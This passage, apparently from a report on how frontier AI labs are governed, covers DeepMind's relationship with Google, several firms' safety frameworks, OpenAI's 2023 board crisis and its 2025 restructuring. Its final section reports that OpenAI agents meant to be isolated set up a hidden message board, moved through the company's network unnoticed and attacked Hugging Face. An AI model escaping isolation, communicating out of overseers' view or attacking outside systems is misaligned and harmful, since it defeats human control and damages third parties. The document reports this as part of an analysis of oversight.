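Google had a reasonable case for refusing, because few owners would give up control of a company while continuing to fund losses as large as DeepMind's. Google had bought DeepMind at a price the founders accepted and had paid its bills for seven years. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and in that year's accounts another Alphabet company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed.

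Company law left the decision about separating DeepMind to Alphabet's directors. They could probably have defended a separation in court by pointing to the license and to the researchers the move would help retain, and they could have defended a refusal even more easily.

Google's money also let DeepMind spend about four years on AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, though the project brought in almost no revenue at the time. When AlphaFold was already the best system of its kind in the world, the project's leader wanted to move on. Hassabis replaced him and continued the work until the system was accurate enough to be useful to biologists. Hassabis and John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2024. A startup that had to impress investors every eighteen months might have ended such a project early.

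Mallaby rejects the common complaint in London that DeepMind sold too early. He told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that Hassabis had cunningly persuaded Californians to pay for a great British research lab. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) draws a similar lesson from Mallaby's book, that the sale gave DeepMind a rich parent while OpenAI and Anthropic still have to scramble for cash. An independent DeepMind, with no shares to sell, could not have raised money as they do.

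Hassabis came to prefer influence from inside the company. In this view, a safety-minded person who runs the laboratory can do more than a board that hears about its work a few times a year. Someone inside sees problems early and understands them. But this approach makes the safeguard depend on one person, and Google's chief executive decides who that person is.

### The merger with Google Brain and its aftermath

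Google was cautious with chatbots while its search business was safe. By 2021 it had a capable one, LaMDA, but kept it from general release, with managers citing the risk to the company's reputation. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed this within weeks. Hassabis said "This is war" when Mallaby visited him soon afterwards.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. Pichai announced on Google's blog that Hassabis would lead the development of the company's most capable AI systems, and that the research would help power its next generation of products. Hassabis had lost the argument about independence two years earlier, but the merger promoted him to run all of Google's frontier AI. It also made DeepMind much harder to separate from Google, because the laboratory would now make the core of Google's products as well as publish papers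 on subjects like proteins and board games.

In August 2026, after a little over three years as chief executive of Google DeepMind, Hassabis became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the unit's chief technology officer, now runs it and reports to Pichai. Hassabis wrote to staff that, with AGI close at hand, he wanted time to focus on the big picture. In a memo quoted in ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*, Pichai said he and Hassabis had long discussed the new role.

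But several engineers told Nolan (2026), in *Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, that they feared the old separation between DeepMind and its parent was breaking down and that power was moving from London to California. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that London remains central and DeepMind keeps its research autonomy. Even if Google is right, the episode shows a weakness of relying on influence from inside the company. Pichai may still listen to Hassabis, but Hassabis no longer manages the people who build and release the models.

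The change also came at a time of commercial pressure. Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google had unveiled in May, had missed three release dates, and several prominent researchers had gone to rivals. People inside the company blamed the delays partly on low morale, so the delays are not evidence of caution. In a message to staff, Kavukcuoglu promised responsible development along with "absolute intention and velocity."

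Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, announced his departure on the same day. He and three colleagues are founding Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation in which Google will invest. Dean told the *New York Times* that the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Google was thus willing to fund an organization with a public mission in its charter, as long as the organization was new and did not own Google's main AI models.

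### Who approves a release at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves new models, according to Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026). Applications built on those models go through separate reviews. The progress report and Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page also describe several councils at the company.

| Body | Who runs it or sits on it | What it does |
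| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch Review forum | Google DeepMind; Google's report names no members | Approves model releases |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice president | Checks research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles and advises teams |
| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg, co-founder | Works on extreme risks from future systems |
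| AGI Futures Council | Google's senior managers and members of Alphabet's board | Makes recommendations on AGI to the board and management |

Only the first of these bodies has a stated power over releases, and everyone on the list works for Google or helps govern Alphabet. The AGI Futures Council's role is to recommend, but it gives directors a way to hear about long-term risks before they become a crisis, which many boards lack. All of these bodies sit below Pichai, then Alphabet's directors, and finally Page and Brin, who together hold about 52 percent of the votes.

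The reviewers apply the current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026. It defines "critical capability levels," at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. The levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and AI that speeds up AI research. This version added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but less than severe.

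Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, staff test how close it is to each level. If it reaches none, Google treats the risk as acceptable. If it reaches one, staff add safeguards, test those, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For a critical level they must also draw up a safety case, a written argument that the model is safe enough to deploy.

The framework requires less before a model's release. Google requires deployment safeguards before outsiders can use a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but not for internal use or further training. It requires adequate security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, at every stage. For models that could accelerate AI research, Google also requires deployment safeguards for high-risk internal uses. Safeguards before release matter because the OpenAI incidents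 of mid-2026 began during internal training and testing.

Google also lets the reviewers consider rivals' products when judging misuse. Under the framework, if equally capable models are already available with few safeguards, Google considers the additional risk from its own release probably low. This is sensible as a calculation of marginal harm, since a criminal can use the other model. But it also makes Google's standard depend on the least careful developer near the frontier, and two developers could each justify a release by pointing to the other. Google acknowledges that some safeguards help society much less unless the whole industry adopts them.

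*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 commentary by a staff member of the research organization GovAI, welcomes the framework's earlier thresholds and stronger protection against insiders. It is less positive about the new governance section, which assigns responsibilities only in general terms and does not name who can block a deployment or explain what happens when internal teams disagree. Google may involve outside experts "as needed," but it does not commit to when they will take part or what they will see.

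Outsiders test Google's models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section on independent external testing, and Google gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, early access to the earlier Gemini 3. These testers can find dangers that Google missed, but they cannot delay a launch if Google disagrees with them.

Companies can break even public promises when no outsider can enforce them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google repeated a commitment to publish information about its models' capabilities, limits and risks. In March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card, the document that normally contains this information. Fortune (2025) reported the omission as an apparent breach. Google replied that the model had gone through testing before release, and it published a card about three weeks after the launch. The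 delay probably harmed no one, but the Launch Review forum evidently did not hold the launch until the card was ready.

### What Google changed in its AI principles

Google adopted its AI principles in 2018, after thousands of employees protested a project that used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. The principles included a list of uses the company would not pursue: weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and anything that goes against international law and human rights.

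In February 2025 Google removed the list, which it could do without asking anyone outside the company. The new principles call for human oversight, due diligence and alignment with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google may therefore work on weapons if it judges the work lawful and properly supervised. It argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share their values should work together on national security. Reasonable people hold that view, and the old list was blunt.

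Hassabis co-wrote the post that announced the change. Eleven years earlier, he had agreed to sell DeepMind only if military uses were excluded. He may have changed his mind on the merits, as many people in technology did after Russia invaded Ukraine. Either way, a restriction that depended on his influence inside Google could not outlast his support for it.

In April 2026 Google signed an agreement that lets the American military use its AI. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), several employees publicly said they had resigned over it. Google has not published the terms of its 2014 DeepMind acquisition, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them still apply.

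### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX

Zuckerberg controls about 61 percent of the votes at Meta while owning roughly an eighth of the company. Other shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, but the proposals fail because he votes against them. In its February 2025 safety framework, Meta committed to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. Only Meta's senior leaders decide whether a model meets that description.

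Meta's Oversight Board, which the company finances through an independent trust, can overrule it on whether a particular post stays on Facebook or Instagram, and Meta has agreed to obey those rulings. A founder with majority control can therefore give outsiders binding power over some decisions. Zuckerberg has done so for individual posts but not for the release of AI models.

Microsoft has no controlling founder, and no investor holds as much as a tenth of the votes. Its shareholders could in principle replace the board over a reckless release, but the largest are index funds, which hold shares in nearly every big company and rarely try to replace boards. Microsoft's 2025 framework commits it to pause work on a model if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, but the company's own executives decide whether a risk meets that condition.

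Suleyman, who had pushed for DeepMind's independence, joined Microsoft in 2024 to run its consumer AI business and later took charge of a team working towards superintelligence. In December 2025 he said that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that could escape human control. In September 2026 Microsoft drafted a code of conduct for its models. A draft code is easier to change than a charter. Users and critics can compare a model's behavior with the code, but it doesn't give them a say in whether Microsoft releases the model.

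Amazon is similar. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, holds less than a tenth of the votes, and professional managers run the company. Under its 2025 framework, Amazon will not deploy a model that crosses a critical threshold without suitable safeguards, and its executives judge whether they are suitable. Amazon's stake in Anthropic, like Google's, gives it no say over that company's releases.

Musk holds a majority of the votes at SpaceX, which gives him control of xAI too. xAI began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. Musk could drop that status without any outsider's permission, and xAI had done so by May 2024, long before it became part of SpaceX.

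Governments are the only outsiders who have forced xAI to retreat, and they acted after a release. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked its chatbot, Grok, because people were using it to make sexualized images of real women and children. Within days the company restricted the image feature.

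## Why did OpenAI's nonprofit board lose control in 2023?

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire him left the board. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make OpenAI's employees stay without him, and Microsoft had offered to hire every employee.

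### A nonprofit to compete with Google

In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' correspondence. Altman proposed a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world and pay its researchers like startup employees. In June he suggested that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, should decide how to use the technology when the answer wasn't obvious. He added that whoever ran the research team probably shouldn't be one of the five.

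By November, Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk already doubted the legal form and thought an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit alongside it would probably work better.

In its announcement that December, OpenAI (2015) said that having no financial obligations would let it concentrate on benefiting people, and that its funders had committed $1 billion. Musk had pushed for that figure because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and he had promised to cover whatever others did not. The donors gave much less. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) puts the nonprofit's donations at less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else.

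OpenAI raced against DeepMind even though it had no shareholders. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to his new recruits, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, OpenAI was a team with high enmity, although none of its members could profit from winning.

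### The dispute over money and control

In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told Musk that the lab needed to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, to 5,000. That would cost up to $18 million over the next year, and hardware spending would then have to grow exponentially. Sutskever thought OpenAI could ultimately build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware, but $10 billion was roughly 70 times what donors gave.

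OpenAI (2024) published many of the messages from the dispute that followed. It was defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, so the selection presumably favors its side, but the messages show that everyone involved was willing to give up the pure nonprofit. After a meeting that July, co-founder Greg Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right at the beginning but might no longer be. Brockman and Sutskever agreed.

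The founders could not agree on who would control the new company. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own more than half of the equity. In September he proposed to appoint four directors while the other founders held three seats, which would give him "initial control." He expected to lose that control quickly as the board grew to perhaps 16 members, with his four seats making up a quarter. But his proposal required all but one of the existing directors to approve each new member, so his four appointees could have blocked every newcomer and kept their majority.

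Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk on September 20 that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI." They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had kept them from pressing the question of control earlier. Musk replied that they could leave or continue as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

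In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that the people he was talking to had an appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. Musk wanted his car company, Tesla, to absorb OpenAI, and he left the board in February when the others would not agree. That December he told them that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year immediately, or they should "forget it."

### The Charter and the capped-profit company

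In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI declared that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. It also promised to stop competing with a rival close to building AGI and to assist it instead, but only if the rival was a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project." OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

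OpenAI's promise to help a rival was unusual for a laboratory, but OpenAI would decide whether the rival was close enough to building AGI and shared its values. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. A laboratory trying to lead the field has good reasons to conclude that its closest rival doesn't qualify for help. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview from November 2025, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer explained that the promise had survived that year's restructuring. But the principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 leave it out, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

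In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, which would employ most of the staff and could sell stakes to investors. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they invested, and any returns above that would go to the nonprofit. If a $10 million stake earned $3 billion, for example, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive $2 billion.

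OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) later gave a safety reason for the cap when it explained that limited returns would reduce the temptation to pursue profit without bound and deploy something catastrophically dangerous. The economic models described earlier support the idea that a smaller prize gives a developer less reason to hurry. But a cap of 100 times the investment doesn't limit an investor's returns until the company has succeeded on a scale that very few companies reach. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

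The nonprofit formally kept a great deal of power. Its board controlled the company, whose first duty was to the Charter. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed documents accepting that the Charter came first, even if that meant losing their whole stake. A draft reply to Musk from October 2022, which OpenAI released with the other messages, describes the board as able to cancel all equity if safety required it.

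OpenAI's 2019 arrangement also gave employees equity in the company for the first time. The original researchers had received shares in Y Combinator's startups, a plan Altman had liked because their gains would not depend on what they built. Now the people who built the models would lose money if the board did something that hurt the company.

### Microsoft's position

Microsoft's first deal with OpenAI was small: under terms Altman sent to Musk in September 2016, OpenAI would get $60 million of computing for $10 million. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the capped-profit company in 2019, and by November 2023 it had pledged up to $13 billion, nearly 100 times what donors had given the nonprofit. It also supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained and ran its models.

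Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board, so it could not vote on Altman's dismissal. But the nonprofit could no longer pay for frontier research without Microsoft, which also had a license to OpenAI's technology that would last until OpenAI reached AGI. If OpenAI's researchers wanted to leave together, Microsoft could offer them money, computers and the right to keep using much of their earlier work. DeepMind's founders had none of these when they tried to gain independence from Google.

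### November 17 to 21, 2023

Three directors left OpenAI's board during 2023 and nobody replaced them. The six who remained were Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who worked at OpenAI, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. Under the bylaws, a majority could remove any director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting, so four votes were enough to dismiss Altman.

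Sutskever had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. At the independent directors' request, he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo using a form of disappearing email and did not tell Altman, because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear."

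The majority was also fragile. In October, Toner had published an article that praised Anthropic and criticized OpenAI, and Sutskever had discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board. If an ally of Altman had taken her seat, the directors who wanted him out would have had only three of the six votes.

On November 17, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board." Murati became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as its chairman, and he resigned from the company within hours. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

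Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the board to bring Altman back. Microsoft finished the legal work for a new subsidiary within 24 hours of the firing, according to The American Bazaar. Meanwhile, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over the combined company. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive. He did not know which side made the first approach. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

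On Sunday Altman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. That night Microsoft committed to hiring Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them.

The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that by the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97 percent) had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. The employees said that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, and complained that the directors had "never provided any written evidence" for their accusations. The signatories included Murati, the source of most of the screenshots, and Sutskever, who publicly apologized for his part in the firing. Investors were exploring a lawsuit. The three remaining directors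 were still willing to wait and see how many employees would actually quit.

The board gave in on Tuesday, and Altman returned as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back then, and Altman accepted an outside investigation.

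### Whether the firing was about safety

A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, the old board fired Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The lawyers found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." Altman rejoined the board the day OpenAI published the summary.

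This is good evidence that the directors were not trying to stop a particular dangerous model, as some people speculated at the time. But trust and safety are hard to separate when a board learns about safety mainly from the chief executive. In a May 2024 interview, Toner accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. She testified in 2026 that the directors' concerns included his honesty and his resistance to board oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Altman disputed in court that he was dishonest.

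One section of Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about a senior lawyer's view of the company's Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. The dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever hadn't asked the lawyer about it, and he acknowledged under oath that he had known of it only second-hand. The allegation may be true, but the directors had not confirmed it when they acted on the memo.

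### Why the directors gave in

The nonprofit's legal control worked. Four directors without a majority of the equity dismissed the head of one of the most valuable startups in the world, and no investor could vote to reverse the decision. The directors gave in before any court considered the matter, and WilmerHale later found that they had been entitled to dismiss him. The structure let the nonprofit appoint the company's managers, but it did not cover most of the company's value, which lay in employees who could resign and computers that belonged to Microsoft.

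The directors also handled the firing badly. WilmerHale found that they had acted hastily, without a full inquiry, without telling important partners beforehand and without hearing Altman's side. Sutskever blamed their inexperience. His memo named several people who could confirm its claims, but he did not speak to them and didn't know whether the other directors had. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could not get clear answers from the board and called the affair "amateur city," according to Courthouse News. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts that even Shear, whom the directors had just appointed, threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing.

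Secrecy before the vote was reasonable, because the directors had a majority of one and thought Altman would break it up if he learned of their plans. That reason no longer applied once he was gone, but they still gave the staff only one vague sentence of explanation, perhaps to protect the executives who had complained. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. A documented explanation on Friday afternoon might have divided the staff, and it would at least have given Shear something to defend.

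Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Nobody has shown how much the wish to protect their equity contributed to the staff revolt, compared with loyalty to Altman, anger at the board or pressure from colleagues. That motive doesn't easily explain Sutskever's actions. He voted for the firing even though he held a stake that, according to CTech, was worth about $5 billion two years later. He testified that he hadn't worried about his equity that weekend and had changed sides because he thought the company would otherwise be destroyed.

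Microsoft's offer probably mattered more than the equity. It let employees threaten to move together, within days, to an employer that already had the computers. Otherwise, those who quit would have scattered among several rivals or waited for Altman to raise money for a new company. Signing the letter carried little risk, and they wrote only that they "may choose to resign." Perhaps far fewer than 747 would have gone, but the directors could not have found out without risking the whole company.

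The board considered letting OpenAI collapse. When executives warned that the company would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, board member Helen Toner answered that it would be consistent. Many employees were appalled, but her answer is a defensible reading of the nonprofit's purpose. Its certificate of incorporation committed it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a charity with that purpose could have good reason to close a dangerous company. But closing OpenAI would not have stopped the work. Altman and much of the staff would have continued it at Microsoft, an ordinary corporation whose directors had no duty to follow OpenAI's Charter. By reinstating Altman, the board at least kept the company under the nonprofit's legal control.

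The threat of a mass departure therefore decided the outcome, and the directors' silence helped make that threat nearly unanimous. A better-prepared board might have won, but it would still have been trying to govern a company whose staff and main supplier could carry on without it. A nonprofit that did not need frontier models or billions of dollars would not have faced this problem.

### The loss of safety staff in 2024

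Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. He and Jan Leike had led its Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by that time. Leike resigned the same week as Sutskever and wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other groups.

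More staff left OpenAI later in 2024. John Schulman, a co-founder who led work on alignment, went to Anthropic in August. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, left in October, and OpenAI also disbanded his team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had resigned that spring because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. In August, he estimated that the number of staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

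Researchers who left OpenAI gave different reasons. Leike and Kokotajlo blamed the company's priorities. Schulman wrote that he wanted to focus on alignment research and was not leaving for lack of support. Brundage wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. Sutskever testified that he had "a big new vision" better suited to a new company, and he founded Safe Superintelligence.

OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, so some may have kept their real reasons for leaving to themselves. OpenAI dropped the practice in May 2024, after journalists exposed it. Leike's account is strong evidence that the head of a safety team could not get the resources he thought he needed. It does not show that the board's defeat was the reason, because OpenAI had been turning towards products since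 it released ChatGPT a year before the firing, and rivals were competing hard for the same researchers.

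## What can the OpenAI Foundation stop since the 2025 restructuring?

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its operating company into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and renamed the nonprofit that controls it the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. It has formally asked for a delay twice. Outsiders do not know whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs before OpenAI's agents attacked the platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

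OpenAI's first proposal, in December 2024, would have left the nonprofit to run charitable programs in health care, education and science, with no more say over the company than any minority shareholder. The attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The two offices then negotiated conditions for allowing the restructuring.

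### Appointing and removing directors

The Foundation's control rests on a special class of shares, the Class N common stock. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the Foundation's board alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, and it can also remove them. If the Foundation's directors believe that the company is about to do something dangerous and that its chief executive will not listen, they can replace the company's directors with new ones, who can then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. The nonprofit's board used a similar power against Sam Altman in 2023, but at that time it could dismiss him directly.

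Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, but shareholders can also remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers and advocates who opposed the change, cites a clause in the company's charter that lets holders of two-thirds of the shares dismiss directors. These shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months.

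When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft owned roughly 27 percent and, by OpenAI's account, current and former employees and other investors owned 47 percent. To remove directors without the Foundation's votes, holders of about nine-tenths of the other 74 percent would have had to vote together to reach two-thirds. They could have removed three of the company's nine directors a year, and the Foundation would have chosen the replacements. That would be a slow way to take over a company, but a director who could lose a seat this way has some reason not to anger investors.

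The Foundation's 26 percent stake has probably shrunk since the restructuring. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If it issued new shares for all of that money, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22 percent (26 × 730/852). This does not affect its right to appoint directors, which comes from its Class N stock.

The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its main assets, issue more Class N stock or weaken that stock's rights. With a few exceptions, it needs the same approval to create other shares that vote for directors. These rules keep the company from diluting the Foundation's control without its agreement, but the Foundation can still give up that control, because the memorandum leaves the decision to its board. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general 21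 days before it consents to a change of control or a material reduction in its rights, which would give the state time to go to court.

### Decisions that may consider only the mission

The law normally requires a public benefit corporation's directors to balance different interests, but OpenAI's charter exempts safety and security issues from this requirement. On those issues, directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest." Delaware law allows this exemption because a charter can change how a board manages a company.

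Directors who hold back a profitable model on safety grounds can cite the charter if shareholders complain, and they cannot justify releasing it by arguing that investors needed the revenue. The charter's wording also seems to rule out the more tempting argument that a launch would pay for more charity by raising the value of the Foundation's own shares.

The rule binds the company's directors and the members of the SSC, but not directly the managers and engineers who make most safety decisions. OpenAI also hasn't explained publicly what it counts as a safety or security issue. The release of a powerful model surely qualifies, but a contract with the Pentagon or a campaign against a safety law might not.

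The mission no longer mentions safety. Fortune (2026) quoted the nonprofit scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, who thinks this will make it hard to hold either board accountable for safety. The charter partly addresses his concern because it names safety and security, but directors must judge those issues by a mission that omits them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the mission as including the safe development of AGI, so at least one of the officials who can enforce the mission reads it more broadly than its wording.

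### What the SSC can halt

The board set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 to make recommendations, and Altman was one of its first four members (OpenAI, 2024). That September, the board gave the committee authority to oversee safety in model development and deployment, and Altman left it. The SSC remained a committee of the nonprofit after the restructuring.

Under the California memorandum, the SSC can halt a release or order smaller safety measures, even if the company's own thresholds would allow the release to go ahead unchanged. The memorandum also calls for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security.

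The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, is not allowed to be a director of the company, but he can attend all meetings of its board and committees and receives everything its directors receive. This is much better access than Google's ethics board for DeepMind had. But most of what directors receive comes from management, so an incident that managers consider minor may never reach him.

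It is less clear whether the committee could stop a training run or an internal test. A right to approve safety-related actions might cover both, but the memorandum mentions only halting a release. The contract and the board resolution of September 2024 would probably settle the question, but OpenAI had published neither by September 2026.

### What the nonprofit gave up

Not For Private Gain compared the final structure with OpenAI's earlier one and with the plan of December 2024.

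| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's power over the company | Manages it | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors; approves safety and security actions |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 percent, plus all returns above investors' caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26 percent, then worth $130 billion, plus a warrant |
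| Special right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No |

The nonprofit gave up the caps on investors' returns in exchange for a much larger ordinary stake. This leaves it richer than under the old arrangement if OpenAI becomes one of the world's most valuable companies, but probably poorer if OpenAI earns far more than that. For example, if the company paid out $10 trillion and the caps limited investors to $2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $8 trillion under the old arrangement, whereas a 26 percent stake would bring it $2.6 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps, so the real limit may have been higher or lower.

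The warrant, a right to receive more shares later, pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed and could bias the SSC. The Foundation's 26 percent stake has a similar effect. The charter requires directors to ignore both in safety decisions, but nobody can check what they consider when they vote.

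The nonprofit also lost its authority over everyday business. The old board could have put the mission first when it chose partners or customers. The nonprofit could also have decided not to sell AGI at all, because Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. The Foundation can now make such decisions only if it can treat them as matters of safety or security.

In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), who chairs both boards, defended the exchange by arguing that the nonprofit now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. The Foundation promised to spend an initial $25 billion on curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks. Taylor also called the structure the strongest form of mission-focused governance in the industry.

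The board's old powers were broader, but when it used the strongest of them in 2023, by dismissing the chief executive, it was defeated within days. A veto over a single model may be easier to use, because investors lose less from a delay of a few weeks and employees who would quit to save a popular leader are less likely to quit over one.

### The two delays

Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning the charitable purpose he had funded. The case, *Musk v. Altman*, went to trial in the spring of 2026 but did not undo the restructuring. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the Foundation still held its Class N stock in September and nobody had amended the company's charter.

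The trial also produced the best public evidence of what the SSC does. Kolter testified that the committee twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models." On many other occasions it asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. He said the company had not pushed back.

Kolter's sworn testimony is more evidence than anyone has provided for the review bodies at Google, Meta or Microsoft, and it is the kind of proof that Rosenbacke and colleagues wanted from developers. But Kolter chairs the committee and has an interest in making it look effective, and the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. The company's lack of pushback could mean that it respects the committee, or that the delays were short and did it little harm.

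Bret Taylor's testimony was less reassuring when he was asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He said that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety," and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization." Not For Private Gain objects that this description leaves out the Foundation's duty to oversee the company's safety decisions, although a grantmaking nonprofit can reasonably choose not to do its own research.

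### The Hugging Face incident as a test of oversight

Because the Hugging Face incident happened before any release, it turned on a series of smaller decisions by staff.

In the first known warning, months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures.

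On May 12, agents that were meant to be isolated began exchanging messages on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's network. A team noticed the message board that month but did not understand its significance. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the suspicious activity to agents that were using the message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

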